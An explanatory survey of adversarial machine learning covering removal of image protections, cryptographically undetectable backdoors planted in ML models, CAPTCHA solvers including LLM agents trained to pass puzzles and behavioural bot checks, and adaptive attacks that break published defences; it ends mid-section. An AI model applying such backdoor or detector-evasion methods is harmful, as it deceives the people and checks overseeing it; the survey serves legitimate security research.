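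*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) directly applies the argument for training on the attack. It assumes that a copyist can run a public protection tool on any picture and so make matching pairs of clean and protected images. A neural network learns from these pairs to reconstruct the alteration, then subtracts it from the picture. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed detected pictures protected by NightShade, a related tool, with 99.98% accuracy. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this success to the regular structure of existing alterations, which suggests that a less regular one would be harder to learn. The pairs may be unnecessary, since ready-made image models removed protection without them in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes*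 (2026), and beat INSIGHT, a specialised removal method, on pictures protected with Mist.

Companies and copyists can sample these attacks because every user runs the same public procedure. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool that altered each person's pictures with a different secret might prevent this, but they say designing one is an open problem and that it would still fail against a company that waits.

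### An attack that the defender cannot sample

Secrecy can let an attacker go first and still win. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company is the attacker, and it plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change the model's answers. Any applicant can then get a loan by changing a few digits of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company sells applicants the right digits. The bank moves second, since it can test, retrain or reject the finished model, but it has no altered applications to train on and no way to generate any.

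One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing any message and a public key for checking whether a signature is valid. The company adds a signature checker to the model that treats part of each application as a signature on the rest. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally. When the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer.

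Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one application on which the original and altered models disagree. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help anyone make another. The bank may not be able to remove the backdoor with a little extra training, because the company can rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. However, the bank might notice the checker if it inspects the network's inner workings.

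A different construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers, and the company tampers only with how it draws those numbers. To detect the tampering, the bank would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. This backdoor is easier to copy, though, because the company adds the same secret pattern to every application it alters. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the pattern and add it to any number of others, so a bank that sees such a pair can train on the attack.

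Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note two weaknesses in the 2022 work. The constructions that hide from full inspection cover only networks with one hidden layer. In the lattice-based one, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger alterations than the company's own, so the key gives no real advantage. Their own backdoor works in deep networks and provably gives its owner a large advantage. Even a bank with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the altered network from an honest one. The result requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The backdoor also gives the company a different power, which is to make two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

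A defender may not need to see the attack to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user draws a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, without the user having to find out which inputs are bad.

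They extend the idea to models. To find the answer for a suspicious input, they query the suspect model only at random points that look like ordinary data, where a model with good average accuracy is usually right, and compute the answer from the results. This requires a known relation between the answers at different points. Their proofs cover cases in which the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a few other simple kinds of function, and nobody has shown that loan decisions or photographs fit any of these. Averaging over points near the suspicious input, as randomised smoothing does, isn't enough, because the company can corrupt the model's answers at all the nearby points.

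### Alterations that destroy the information

An attacker can also beat a defender who knows the attack by removing the information that the model needs. Suppose people cover their faces with a grey box before they post a photograph. The procedure is fixed, and the company can apply it to as many pictures as it likes. The formula for ε still holds, so measured and true error will be close. But if the 530 celebrities' pictures now look the same and each person has equally many, no model can do better than guess. A guess is wrong 529 times out of 530, so both errors will be about 99.8%.

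Partial overlap also limits accuracy, for the same reason that paired inputs do in Pydi and Jog's theorem. If an alteration makes 30% of one person's pictures indistinguishable from 30% of another's, and both people appear equally often, even the best possible model gets 15% of their pictures wrong.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exclude methods that remove or replace a face from their game, because Fawkes users want other people to recognise them. A portrait that friends can recognise still contains enough information to identify the person, and a painting whose style viewers can see still contains the style, so a good enough model could in principle extract either. Wenger and colleagues suggest that future tools should either stop companies from collecting the pictures or completely disable the extraction of facial features, instead of trying to mislead it with small changes.

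## Text CAPTCHAs: distortions published before the solver was trained

The text in a CAPTCHA, like a portrait or a painting, has to stay recognisable to people after someone alters it to confuse a model. For many years the usual CAPTCHA was a short string of warped letters that the visitor had to type. *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) dates the first generation of CAPTCHAs to 1997 and the name to 2002.

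In Goodfellow's example, the website is the attacker and the owner of the reading program is the defender. Security papers reverse these labels because the program is trying to get past a protection. Here, "the site" means whoever publishes the distorted text, and "the solver" means the reading program or the people who train it. The site moves by choosing a scheme (a program that turns strings of characters into distorted pictures) and putting it on a public page. The solver moves by training on pictures from that page.

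### Single letters and the gaps between them

The earliest text CAPTCHAs had to stop optical character recognition, the software that turns scanned pages into text, so designers mixed fonts and sizes and rotated the letters. *The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014) describes how this stopped working after researchers showed in 2005 that learning algorithms consistently beat people at recognising single distorted characters. From then on, a CAPTCHA's security depended on preventing segmentation, the step in which a program finds where one letter ends and the next begins.

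Sites tried drawing lines through the words or pushing the letters together until they overlapped. When solvers' designers found a flaw in one technique, the site would patch it or switch to another. Lines became less common after a run of successful attacks, and by 2013 almost all the prominent schemes relied on overlapping letters. Each attack took a lot of manual work, because someone had to write a procedure for separating the letters under that particular distortion, and it often failed on the next site.

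### Thirteen schemes out of fifteen

Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, tested one program, Decaptcha, on CAPTCHAs from 15 popular websites and services. They downloaded 11,000 from each and paid online workers to type the answers. Decaptcha cleans up the picture, cuts it into letters, tidies the pieces, recognises each one and corrects the result, for example with a spellchecker. For the main results, they trained it on 500 examples from a scheme and tested it on 1,000 it had not seen.

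Designers of text CAPTCHAs had aimed to hold programs to one success in 10,000 attempts. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell thought this too ambitious, since even random guesses sometimes succeed, and called a scheme broken if at least 1% of the program's answers were right. They let the program decline to answer when it was unsure, because websites usually limit the number of attempts from one IP address.

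By that standard Decaptcha broke 13 of the 15 schemes, with success rates from 2% on the French site Skyrock to 93% on the file-sharing site Megaupload. Many of the schemes failed because their designers had left in some regularity. The games company Blizzard used random screenshots from its games as backgrounds, but drew the letters in a limited number of colours. Decaptcha kept one colour at a time until the remaining blobs looked like letters, and got 70% right. eBay's digits touched each other, but there were always six, all about the same width, so the program could guess where to cut and got 43% right. The news site Slashdot used real words, and relying on the spellchecker raised the success rate from 24% to 35%.

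The solver's success rate was 0% on both Google's own scheme and reCAPTCHA, a service that supplies CAPTCHAs to other websites. Google's scheme varied the number and size of the characters, bent the line of text into a wave and let the letters overlap. It had been in use for more than four years, so a site that moves first can resist solvers for a while. The argument for training on the attack assumes that a model available to the solver does well on the samples, and the researchers did not yet have one for these two schemes.

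### Reading the whole word at once

Decaptcha splits the image into letters before recognising them, so a bad split can make it miss a letter it would otherwise recognise. Two later solvers split and recognised the letters together.

One of them came from a team whose first author was Ian Goodfellow, five years before his lecture. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a neural network to read house numbers in Google's street photographs. The network takes in the whole picture and estimates how many characters it contains and which character stands in each position. The probability of a particular reading s₁ … sₙ of a picture X is the product of these estimates:

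P(s₁ … sₙ | X) = P(length = n | X) × P(s₁ | X) × … × P(sₙ | X)

In a worked example, the picture shows 175. The network puts probability 0.9 on a length of three and 0.9 on each of the correct digits, so 175 scores 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The edge of a door might look like a fourth digit, so a length of four has probability 0.09. The best four-digit reading is 1751, with probability 0.2 on the final 1. It scores 0.9³ × 0.2 × 0.09, or about 0.013, so the network answers 175. The training examples are just pictures and the text they show, so nobody has to mark where the digits are.

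To see whether the method worked on other text, the team tried it on reCAPTCHA, a Google service used by several hundred thousand websites. They adapted the network to read case-sensitive strings of up to eight characters and gave it nine convolutional layers, which detect small patterns anywhere in a picture. After training on millions of pictures from the hardest category of reCAPTCHA puzzles, the network read 99.8% of 100,000 test pictures correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true rate is within about half a percentage point of that figure, at 99% confidence.

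The team belonged to Google's Street View and reCAPTCHA groups, so in effect Google had trained a solver against its own CAPTCHA. An outsider would have found it harder to get millions of labelled images.

Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues needed far fewer. Their program uses bends in the word's upper and lower outlines to mark every plausible cut. It collects all the pieces that could be letters, discards any much narrower or wider than the letters in its training set, and scores the rest by how closely they match labelled examples. Each complete way of dividing up the word then counts as a vote for a reading, weighted by its pieces' scores. For some errors during training, a person told the program whether it had cut in the wrong place or misread a good piece. This raised the success rate by 6.7 percentage points on average.

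They ran the same program with the same settings on eight schemes from six sites. The solver was general in that nobody had to redesign it, but they trained it separately on each scheme with well under 1,000 CAPTCHAs and tested it on about 1,000 others.

| Scheme | Solved by the 2014 program | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu (2011) | 38.68% | 5% |
| Baidu (2013) | 55.22% | 51% |
| CNN | 51.09% | 16% |
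| eBay | 51.39% | 43% |
| reCAPTCHA (2011) | 22.67% | 40.4% |
| reCAPTCHA (2013) | 22.34% | none given |
| Wikipedia | 28.29% | 25% |
| Yahoo | 5.33% | none given |

All eight rates are above 1%. Bursztein and colleagues give 33.34% for reCAPTCHA in their abstract, but their results table and body text both have the lower figures shown here. The 40.4% comes from other researchers, who tuned their solver to the 2011 reCAPTCHA and acknowledged that it could not solve CNN's scheme.

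Baidu and reCAPTCHA each appear twice because they changed their schemes between 2011 and 2013. reCAPTCHA made its distortions more aggressive, but the retrained program's success rate fell by only a third of a percentage point. Baidu switched to hollow letters, and the program did better on them than on the old scheme.

### Why the sites ran out of room

A site can always defeat a solver by making the text illegible, but then its customers can't read it either. Bursztein and colleagues tested whether crowding the letters together could stop their program while leaving the text readable to people. They made six-letter strings at eight spacings, from no extra overlap to an overlap of seven pixels, and gave 2,000 strings at each spacing to online workers and to the program. Both got worse as the letters moved closer together, and when the program's success rate was close to zero, people got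 fewer than 20% of the strings right.

The 1% standard makes it even harder to find a distortion that is both secure and usable. If a solver's mistakes on different letters are independent, it needs to read only about 56% of letters correctly to solve 1% of eight-letter strings, since 0.56⁸ is about 0.01. Under the same assumption, people who read 98% of letters correctly solve only 85% of the strings (0.98⁸), so the site already rejects about one honest attempt in seven. The distortion would therefore have to push machines below 56% per letter while leaving people near 98%, even though machines had been better than people at reading single letters since 2005.

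The standard is a convention, and the operator of a site that blocks an address after a few wrong answers might tolerate a solver that succeeds 1% of the time. The 5% success rate on Yahoo is therefore weaker evidence than the 99.8% on reCAPTCHA. But at most of the rates in the table, a program would need only a few tries.

Training data for the solver was also easy to get. A scheme draws its pictures from one fixed distribution, and anyone can sample it by reloading the page. In the 2011 experiments, 100 labelled CAPTCHAs were enough to show whether Decaptcha could break a scheme. Unlike the company that planted the loan backdoor, a site has to show its altered inputs to every visitor.

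A spammer could also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. Bursztein and colleagues judged that reproducing their program would be harder and more expensive than hiring cheap manual labour. A text CAPTCHA can therefore at best make access more expensive.

Sites designed their schemes in response to existing solvers. They made letters overlap because earlier programs had relied on cutting letters apart. But once a site deployed a new scheme, the scheme stayed the same until the next redesign, and anyone could train a new solver on it in the meantime. The solver therefore moved last in each round, though the rounds together make up a repeated game.

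### Distortions aimed at the solver

Heavier distortion makes CAPTCHAs harder to read for people as well as programs. Shi and colleagues wanted changes that would mislead programs but hardly bother people, so they turned to the small alterations that make image classifiers fail. One of the standard methods they started from changes the pixel that most influences the classifier's answer, then repeats until the answer changes or the method reaches a limit on altered pixels.

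A site can't normally inspect the solvers that visit it, so Shi and colleagues built their own, five for text and four for photographs. They computed alterations to fool these solvers, expecting the same alterations to fool others too. Solvers usually clean a picture before they read it, so the alterations also had to survive cleaning. Their system, aCAPTCHA, tests for this with nine image filters and a conversion to pure black and white. They report that the altered CAPTCHAs were significantly harder for solvers than ordinary ones and about as easy for people.

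These were laboratory tests on standard research datasets. The text experiments used MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits that are much easier to read than the overlapping letters on real sites. The photographs came from another dataset.

The result also depends on the order of play. aCAPTCHA looks for weaknesses in existing solvers, so the site goes second. If the site then publishes the altered pictures, the solvers' owners can download some, pay people to label them and train again. Shi and colleagues note that training on altered pictures protects a network only against the methods that produced those pictures. This is a serious limit for a defender who has to prepare for every possible alteration, but a solver built to get past one site needs to handle only that site's method. To fool the retrained solver, the site would have to compute new alterations against it or against a close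 substitute.

Every solver that broke a text CAPTCHA scheme had first trained on images from that scheme, so these successes give no reason to think that a model can withstand attacks its owner hasn't seen. When Shi and colleagues kept the solvers fixed and let the site respond, the site did well.

### Puzzles with clicks and drags

Sites also tried tasks other than reading, and Bursztein and colleagues list several that were broken. Asirra asked visitors to tell cats from dogs, and a classifier that recognised image textures broke it in less than a year. MintEye asked them to undo the distortion in a picture, which a 23-line program could do. NuCaptcha put its letters in a video, and two teams broke it in different ways.

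More recent puzzles ask the visitor to do something on the page, such as slide a piece into a gap, click icons in a given order or turn an object to match an arrow. A solver for these has to be an agent, a program that repeatedly reads the screen, chooses an action and checks the result. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* tested agents on 225 puzzles of 20 types. The best agent solved 40%, while people solved 93.3%.

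In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wanted a test closer to what agents encounter on the web. They identified the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 real websites, sorted them into 18 types, and simulated a user following links at random to estimate how often each type would appear. They also trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model on synthetic puzzles. Its pass rate, weighted by those frequencies, was 9.4% higher than that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model and the best commercial one they tested.

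By mid-2026 general-purpose models had improved a lot. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on ten types of puzzle, and four read every text CAPTCHA correctly. Results on the other types were less even. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90% across all ten but scored 55.5% on clicking icons in order, and its average fell to 62% on harder versions of five types. These puzzles differ from those in *Open CaptchaWorld*, so the rise from 40% to 90% is only a rough measure of progress. All eight models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

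The solver's advantage is that it can train on the puzzles, which a general-purpose model seeing a puzzle for the first time has not yet done. The early test collections were too small for training, so *CaptchaMind* (2026) introduced 16,000 program-generated puzzles in eight categories. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) followed in September with 50,000 puzzles of 20 types.

Zhang and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open model, to imitate correct solutions to 12,000 of the puzzles. They then had it attempt others and rewarded it using the results from the page's own checker. On 4,000 new puzzles, the model solved 11.4% before this training, 70.5% after imitation, and 71.7% after the second stage. The best of three commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 69.2%, and two people averaged 94.1%. The 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 also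 solved 11.4% without this training, so size alone did not help.

Part of the improvement came from learning to submit an answer. The untrained model pressed the submit button or triggered an automatic submission in only 20.5% of its attempts, and it almost never solved a puzzle that required pressing the button. After the imitation stage, it submitted in 96.8% of attempts. It still did badly on a few types of puzzle. It solved 10.4% of those that ask for every square containing part of an object, compared with 73.5% for people, and 7.3% of those that ask for the total shown on several dice.

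The trained model also did much worse on puzzles from other collections. It solved 51% on *Open CaptchaWorld*, even though Zhang and colleagues had borrowed their 20 types from there, and 20% on Halligan, whose 26 types include some derived from real websites. This fits the theory, which guarantees good results only on the distribution that supplied the training samples. To beat a particular site, the solver would do best to train on that site's puzzles. A live site would supply part of the training signal, because it tells visitors whether they have passed.

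### From answers to behaviour

Google had stopped relying on the distorted text by the time its neural network could read it. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that the network's 99.8% accuracy does not show that reCAPTCHA as a whole was ineffective, because the service already combined several kinds of evidence about each visitor. The text increasingly served to get the visitor to interact with the page.

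Bursztein and colleagues suggested in 2014 that sites could judge visitors by how they solve a test, or by their internet address and location. They had found that people take about 2.6 seconds to start on a random string, plus 0.97 seconds per character. But they dismissed timing as a test by itself, because a program can wait. They also warned that judging visitors by reputation takes a large user base and detailed knowledge of network behaviour, which only big providers have.

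Song and colleagues simulated such checks on eight of their ten puzzle types. A correct answer counted only if the record of clicks and drags supported it. For example, the agent had to have interacted with the page, its drags had to look plausible, and each change in the puzzle had to follow from a legal move.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and valid record of actions |
|---|---|---|
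| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok-4 | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6% | 5.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to third. On puzzles that ask the visitor to restore scrambled tiles, its success rate dropped from 96.5% to zero. These results only roughly indicate how agents would do on real sites, since the rules were much simpler than a commercial bot detector. The rules were also new to the models, so the drop shows how unprepared agents do, and an agent trained on them might regain much of the lost performance. Zhang and colleagues' training data would not be enough for that, because it records separate clicks and drags, not the continuous mouse movements that behavioural detectors examine.

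Behavioural checks make the site the defender and the solver the attacker, like a mail provider and a spammer. With text CAPTCHAs, the solver had the model and the site supplied the inputs. Now the site runs a classifier to tell people from programs, and the solver supplies mouse movements meant to fool it. The site still has to commit first, and the solver can still respond. But the site can keep the classifier on its own servers, so the solver learns little more than whether it passed, whereas the distorted text had to be public.

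## What makes an attacker adaptive

An attacker is adaptive when it responds to the particular defence it faces. It doesn't need to see the model, because it can change its next attempt after learning only whether the last one succeeded. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set three conditions for an adaptive attack. The attacker constructs it after the defender has completely specified the defence, uses knowledge of that defence, and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker has to take the new version into account.

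An attacker must do more than move second to meet these conditions. A spammer who runs a well-known search program against today's filter moves second, but the program's scoring rule and settings were chosen before the filter existed. An adaptive spammer would notice that the program works badly on this filter, find out why and change the program.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that even the strongest existing attacks may work poorly on a new defence, because researchers tuned each one against the defences of its time. A new defence must survive these attacks, but they consider that alone very weak evidence of robustness.

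### What adaptivity is not

Attackers often have other advantages as well, and a test can include any of these without being adaptive.

White-box access is one part of what makes an attacker adaptive. Stochastic activation pruning, a defence from 2018, randomly switches off parts of the network for each input. Its designers had every parameter, but they tested it by changing each picture in a single step along the gradient, the direction in which the network's error rises fastest. They calculated the gradient with one random set of parts switched off, although the network would process the altered picture with a new random set switched off.

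An attacker can use a lot of computation without knowing anything about the defence. For example, Carlini and colleagues suggest, as a basic check, trying at least 10,000 random noise patterns on each picture.

An attacker can also run a strong general-purpose algorithm unchanged. Square Attack makes random changes to a picture and keeps those that move the model's scores toward a wrong answer. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) run it with the same settings on every model. Even without tuning, it can rival white-box attacks.

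In a transfer attack, the attacker makes pictures that fool some other model and submits each one once to the target. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks are little use for testing a defence whose designers report an accuracy under attack below about 50%.

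An attacker can beat some defenses just by retrying. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier that used new random numbers for each answer and misclassified 5% to 10% of ordinary handwritten digits. Anyone could fool it by submitting the same unaltered image until it gave a wrong answer.

An attacker can also be adaptive without any of these advantages. Suppose a spammer reads that a provider's new filter examines only text, and puts the next advertisement in a picture. The spammer has used knowledge of the defence to get past it on the first attempt, without parameters, a published algorithm or a substitute model.

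### Ten detectors and a rewritten objective

Researchers learned how much adaptivity matters from a series of failed defences for image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. They tried attackers who didn't know about the detector, attackers who knew everything about it, and attackers who knew its design and training method but not its parameters.

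One of the detectors, by Gong, Wang and Ku, was a second neural network trained to tell altered pictures from ordinary ones. On handwritten digits it caught 98% of the pictures made by an attacker who didn't know about it. That attacker took an original picture x and a wrong answer t, and searched for the altered picture x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term measures how far the picture has moved from the original. The second, ℓ(x′), is the highest score the classifier gives to any class other than t, minus its score for t, so it falls as the score for t rises relative to the others. It stops falling once t leads by a margin the attacker chooses. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

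The detector appears nowhere in this objective, so nothing steers the search away from pictures that it would flag. Carlini and Wagner therefore combined the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial". The ordinary classes keep their scores, and the extra class gets the score

(D(x) + 1) × (highest ordinary score)

where D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the picture. Suppose the highest ordinary score is 5. If D(x) is 0.2, the extra class scores 6 and wins. If D(x) is −0.4, it scores 3 and an ordinary class wins. To make the combined classifier answer t, a picture has to fool the classifier and get past the detector.

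Carlini and Wagner then ran their original algorithm on the combined classifier, and it succeeded every time. The altered pictures were on average 2.31 units from the originals, compared with 2.05 without the detector.

The same formula failed against a detector by Feinman and colleagues, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags a picture if the answers vary too much. The detector still caught 60% of the new attacks, and a less persistent tester might have concluded that it worked fairly well. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to the detector's use of the classifier's final probabilities to measure variation. These can change by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c balanced the objective.

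Carlini and Wagner dropped the combined classifier, drew several fixed versions of the randomised network, and searched for a picture that all of them would label t. When the versions agree, their answers vary little, so the detector does not flag the picture. This worked 98% of the time but required much larger alterations. On digits they were close to visible, and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 they were five times larger than before but still invisible. Carlini and Wagner consider this the only detector of the ten that they did not completely break.

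Against an attacker with full knowledge, five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Keeping the parameters secret didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of a detector by Grosse and colleagues, each on a different half of the training data. Pictures designed to fool the first copy also fooled the second 98% of the time. This transfer attack was also adaptive, because the first copy included the defence.

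### Hiding the gradient

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient. In gradient masking, a defender makes the gradient useless without removing any of the pictures that the model gets wrong. Athalye and colleagues looked for gradient masking in nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine reported that their models resisted white-box attacks, but none proved it.

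Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially, with an attack that succeeded on 45% of images. Summaries often count all seven as circumvented, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) does. One of the six, a method for detecting altered images, didn't even require an adaptive attack, because it missed high-confidence attacks by someone unaware of it. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push either below the accuracy its designers had reported.

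Thermometer encoding is an example of gradient masking. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. Larger changes do alter the row, though, and can still mislead the classifier.

Athalye and colleagues ran each picture through the real encoding but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. Their attack reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The combination did worse because the designers had trained their network against an attack that was too weak.

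Randomness can also mask the gradient. Xie and colleagues resized each picture at random and added a random border before classifying it. They tested attacks on a few fixed resizing and border patterns and dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random resizings and borders at every step of their attack. This reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

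In other defences, the computation is so long that the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows extremely large. PixelDefend, for example, uses an image-generating model to clean up a picture pixel by pixel. Athalye and colleagues got around this by calculating the gradient as if the cleaning step left the picture unchanged.

### Thirteen defences whose designers had tried

These results changed how researchers tested their work. Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no new defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They re-examined 13 recent defences from three leading conferences, 12 for images and one for speech recognition, including three whose papers had no explicit adaptive test. Without new techniques, they reduced the accuracy of every defence below the published figure, in most cases to the level of an ordinary model.

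Some designers had stopped their attacks too early. One defence combined several networks trained to make different predictions, and its designers reported 48% accuracy against attacks of 10 steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, and running the attack for longer cut it to 20% after 50 steps and 10% after 250. Three attempts from different random starting points brought it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original, and after a few repeats accuracy fell to 0%.

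Other evaluations reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Its designers used the gradient substitution that Athalye and colleagues introduced, but did not average over the random choice of pixels. Adding the averaging reduced accuracy under attack from 35% to 15% for one version and from 50% to 32% for a version with adversarial training.

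Another common mistake was to give the search the wrong objective. Yin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class and rejected a picture if the detector for the predicted class was not confident enough. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to hold, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. But the designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. If the classifier predicts "dog", raising the "cat" detector's score wastes some of the change that the threat model allows. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed both the classifier and the detector at the same wrong class, and repeated this for every wrong class. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

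The Odds Are Odd, a detector by Roth and colleagues, depended on peculiarities of existing attacks. It adds noise to a picture and checks how far the classifier's scores move. Standard attacks produce pictures that the classifier gets wrong either with unusual confidence or by a narrow margin, and the detector can spot both. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attack picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. Once they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the pictures.

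No single method would have defeated all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests that conclusion with a benchmark for breaking image defences autonomously.

### Signs of a weak test

A stronger attacker can always ignore the extra power. If B is a set of attacks that includes everything in a smaller set A, then

max over A of L(m, a) ≤ max over B of L(m, a)

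If a stronger attacker appears to do worse than a weaker one, a pattern known as hardness inversion, the tester has not found the stronger attacker's best attack. Athalye and colleagues list several comparisons that can expose this. Many small steps along the gradient should do better than one large step, white-box attacks better than black-box ones, and attacks allowed a larger change better than those allowed a smaller one. Random guessing should not find a mistake that the gradient search missed.

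The table gives three examples. The thermometer encoding entry is for the version with adversarial training. K-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network, which makes the scores jump unpredictably. Sabre, published in 2024, filters each input before classifying it. Its figures are for spoken commands.

| Defence | Weaker attacker | Accuracy | Stronger attacker | Accuracy |
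|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Pictures made on another model | 67% | Designers' white-box attack | 80% |
| K-Winners-Take-All | Square Attack, using scores only | 20% | Best of three white-box attacks | 32% |
| Sabre | No attack | 84% | PGD with 20 steps | 96% |

If the attacker may change every pixel by half of the full brightness range, they can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so correctly measured accuracy cannot be better than guessing. Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy at this setting for a defence that combines many classifiers. They cited the steep fall in accuracy as the allowed change increased as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues removed an unstable calculation from the code and improved the attack's search. Accuracy at a much smaller allowed change then dropped from a reported 57% to below 5%.

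A test can pass these checks and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy their entire checklist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct check. The tester retrains the model's last layer so that every picture is guaranteed to have a misclassified version nearby, then attacks the modified model. If the attack can't find these known mistakes, it is too weak to judge the original defence.

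### Why AutoAttack is a fixed attack

Because so many designers ran weak tests, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that require no choice of settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the last is Square Attack. A picture counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without randomness. Accuracy was lower than the designers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

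AutoAttack responds to each model by computing new images for it, but its four algorithms, their objectives and their settings have been public since 2020. A designer can now study them before building a defence and may, without intending to cheat, keep whichever version of the defence scores best. The designer then moves second against the algorithms, even though the algorithms move second against the finished model.

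An attack tailored to a defence can be much stronger than a standard one. AutoAttack left a K-Winners-Take-All network with adversarial training at 18.5% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same defence by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, though the two teams may not have used identical networks. But a tailored attack isn't always stronger. Against ME-Net with adversarial training, AutoAttack left 26% accuracy, while the attack Tramèr and colleagues designed left 32%. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test and see it and adaptive attacks as complementary.

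Sabre's designers instead considered an attack adaptive if it chose the best of several options for each input. They ran AutoAttack, which fits that definition, and left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that their test code replaced Sabre's real gradient with a crude estimate. When Carlini changed one line to remove the replacement, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

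The designers revised the code three times, and Carlini attacked each new version with another one-line change. Two of the versions rounded the input, so Carlini ignored the rounding when calculating the gradient. In the last version, following the gradient made the classifier more accurate, so Carlini reversed the direction and accuracy fell to 4%. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time against one version, but rounding alone, which researchers had tested in 2017, had limited attackers to a 13% success rate.

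### A defence that looked right

Sabre's published results contained clear warning signs. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, was a harder case. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and collects predictions from several layers of the network. It then rescales the scores and uses the third-highest across those layers for each class, so an attacker who fools only one or two layers should not change the answer.

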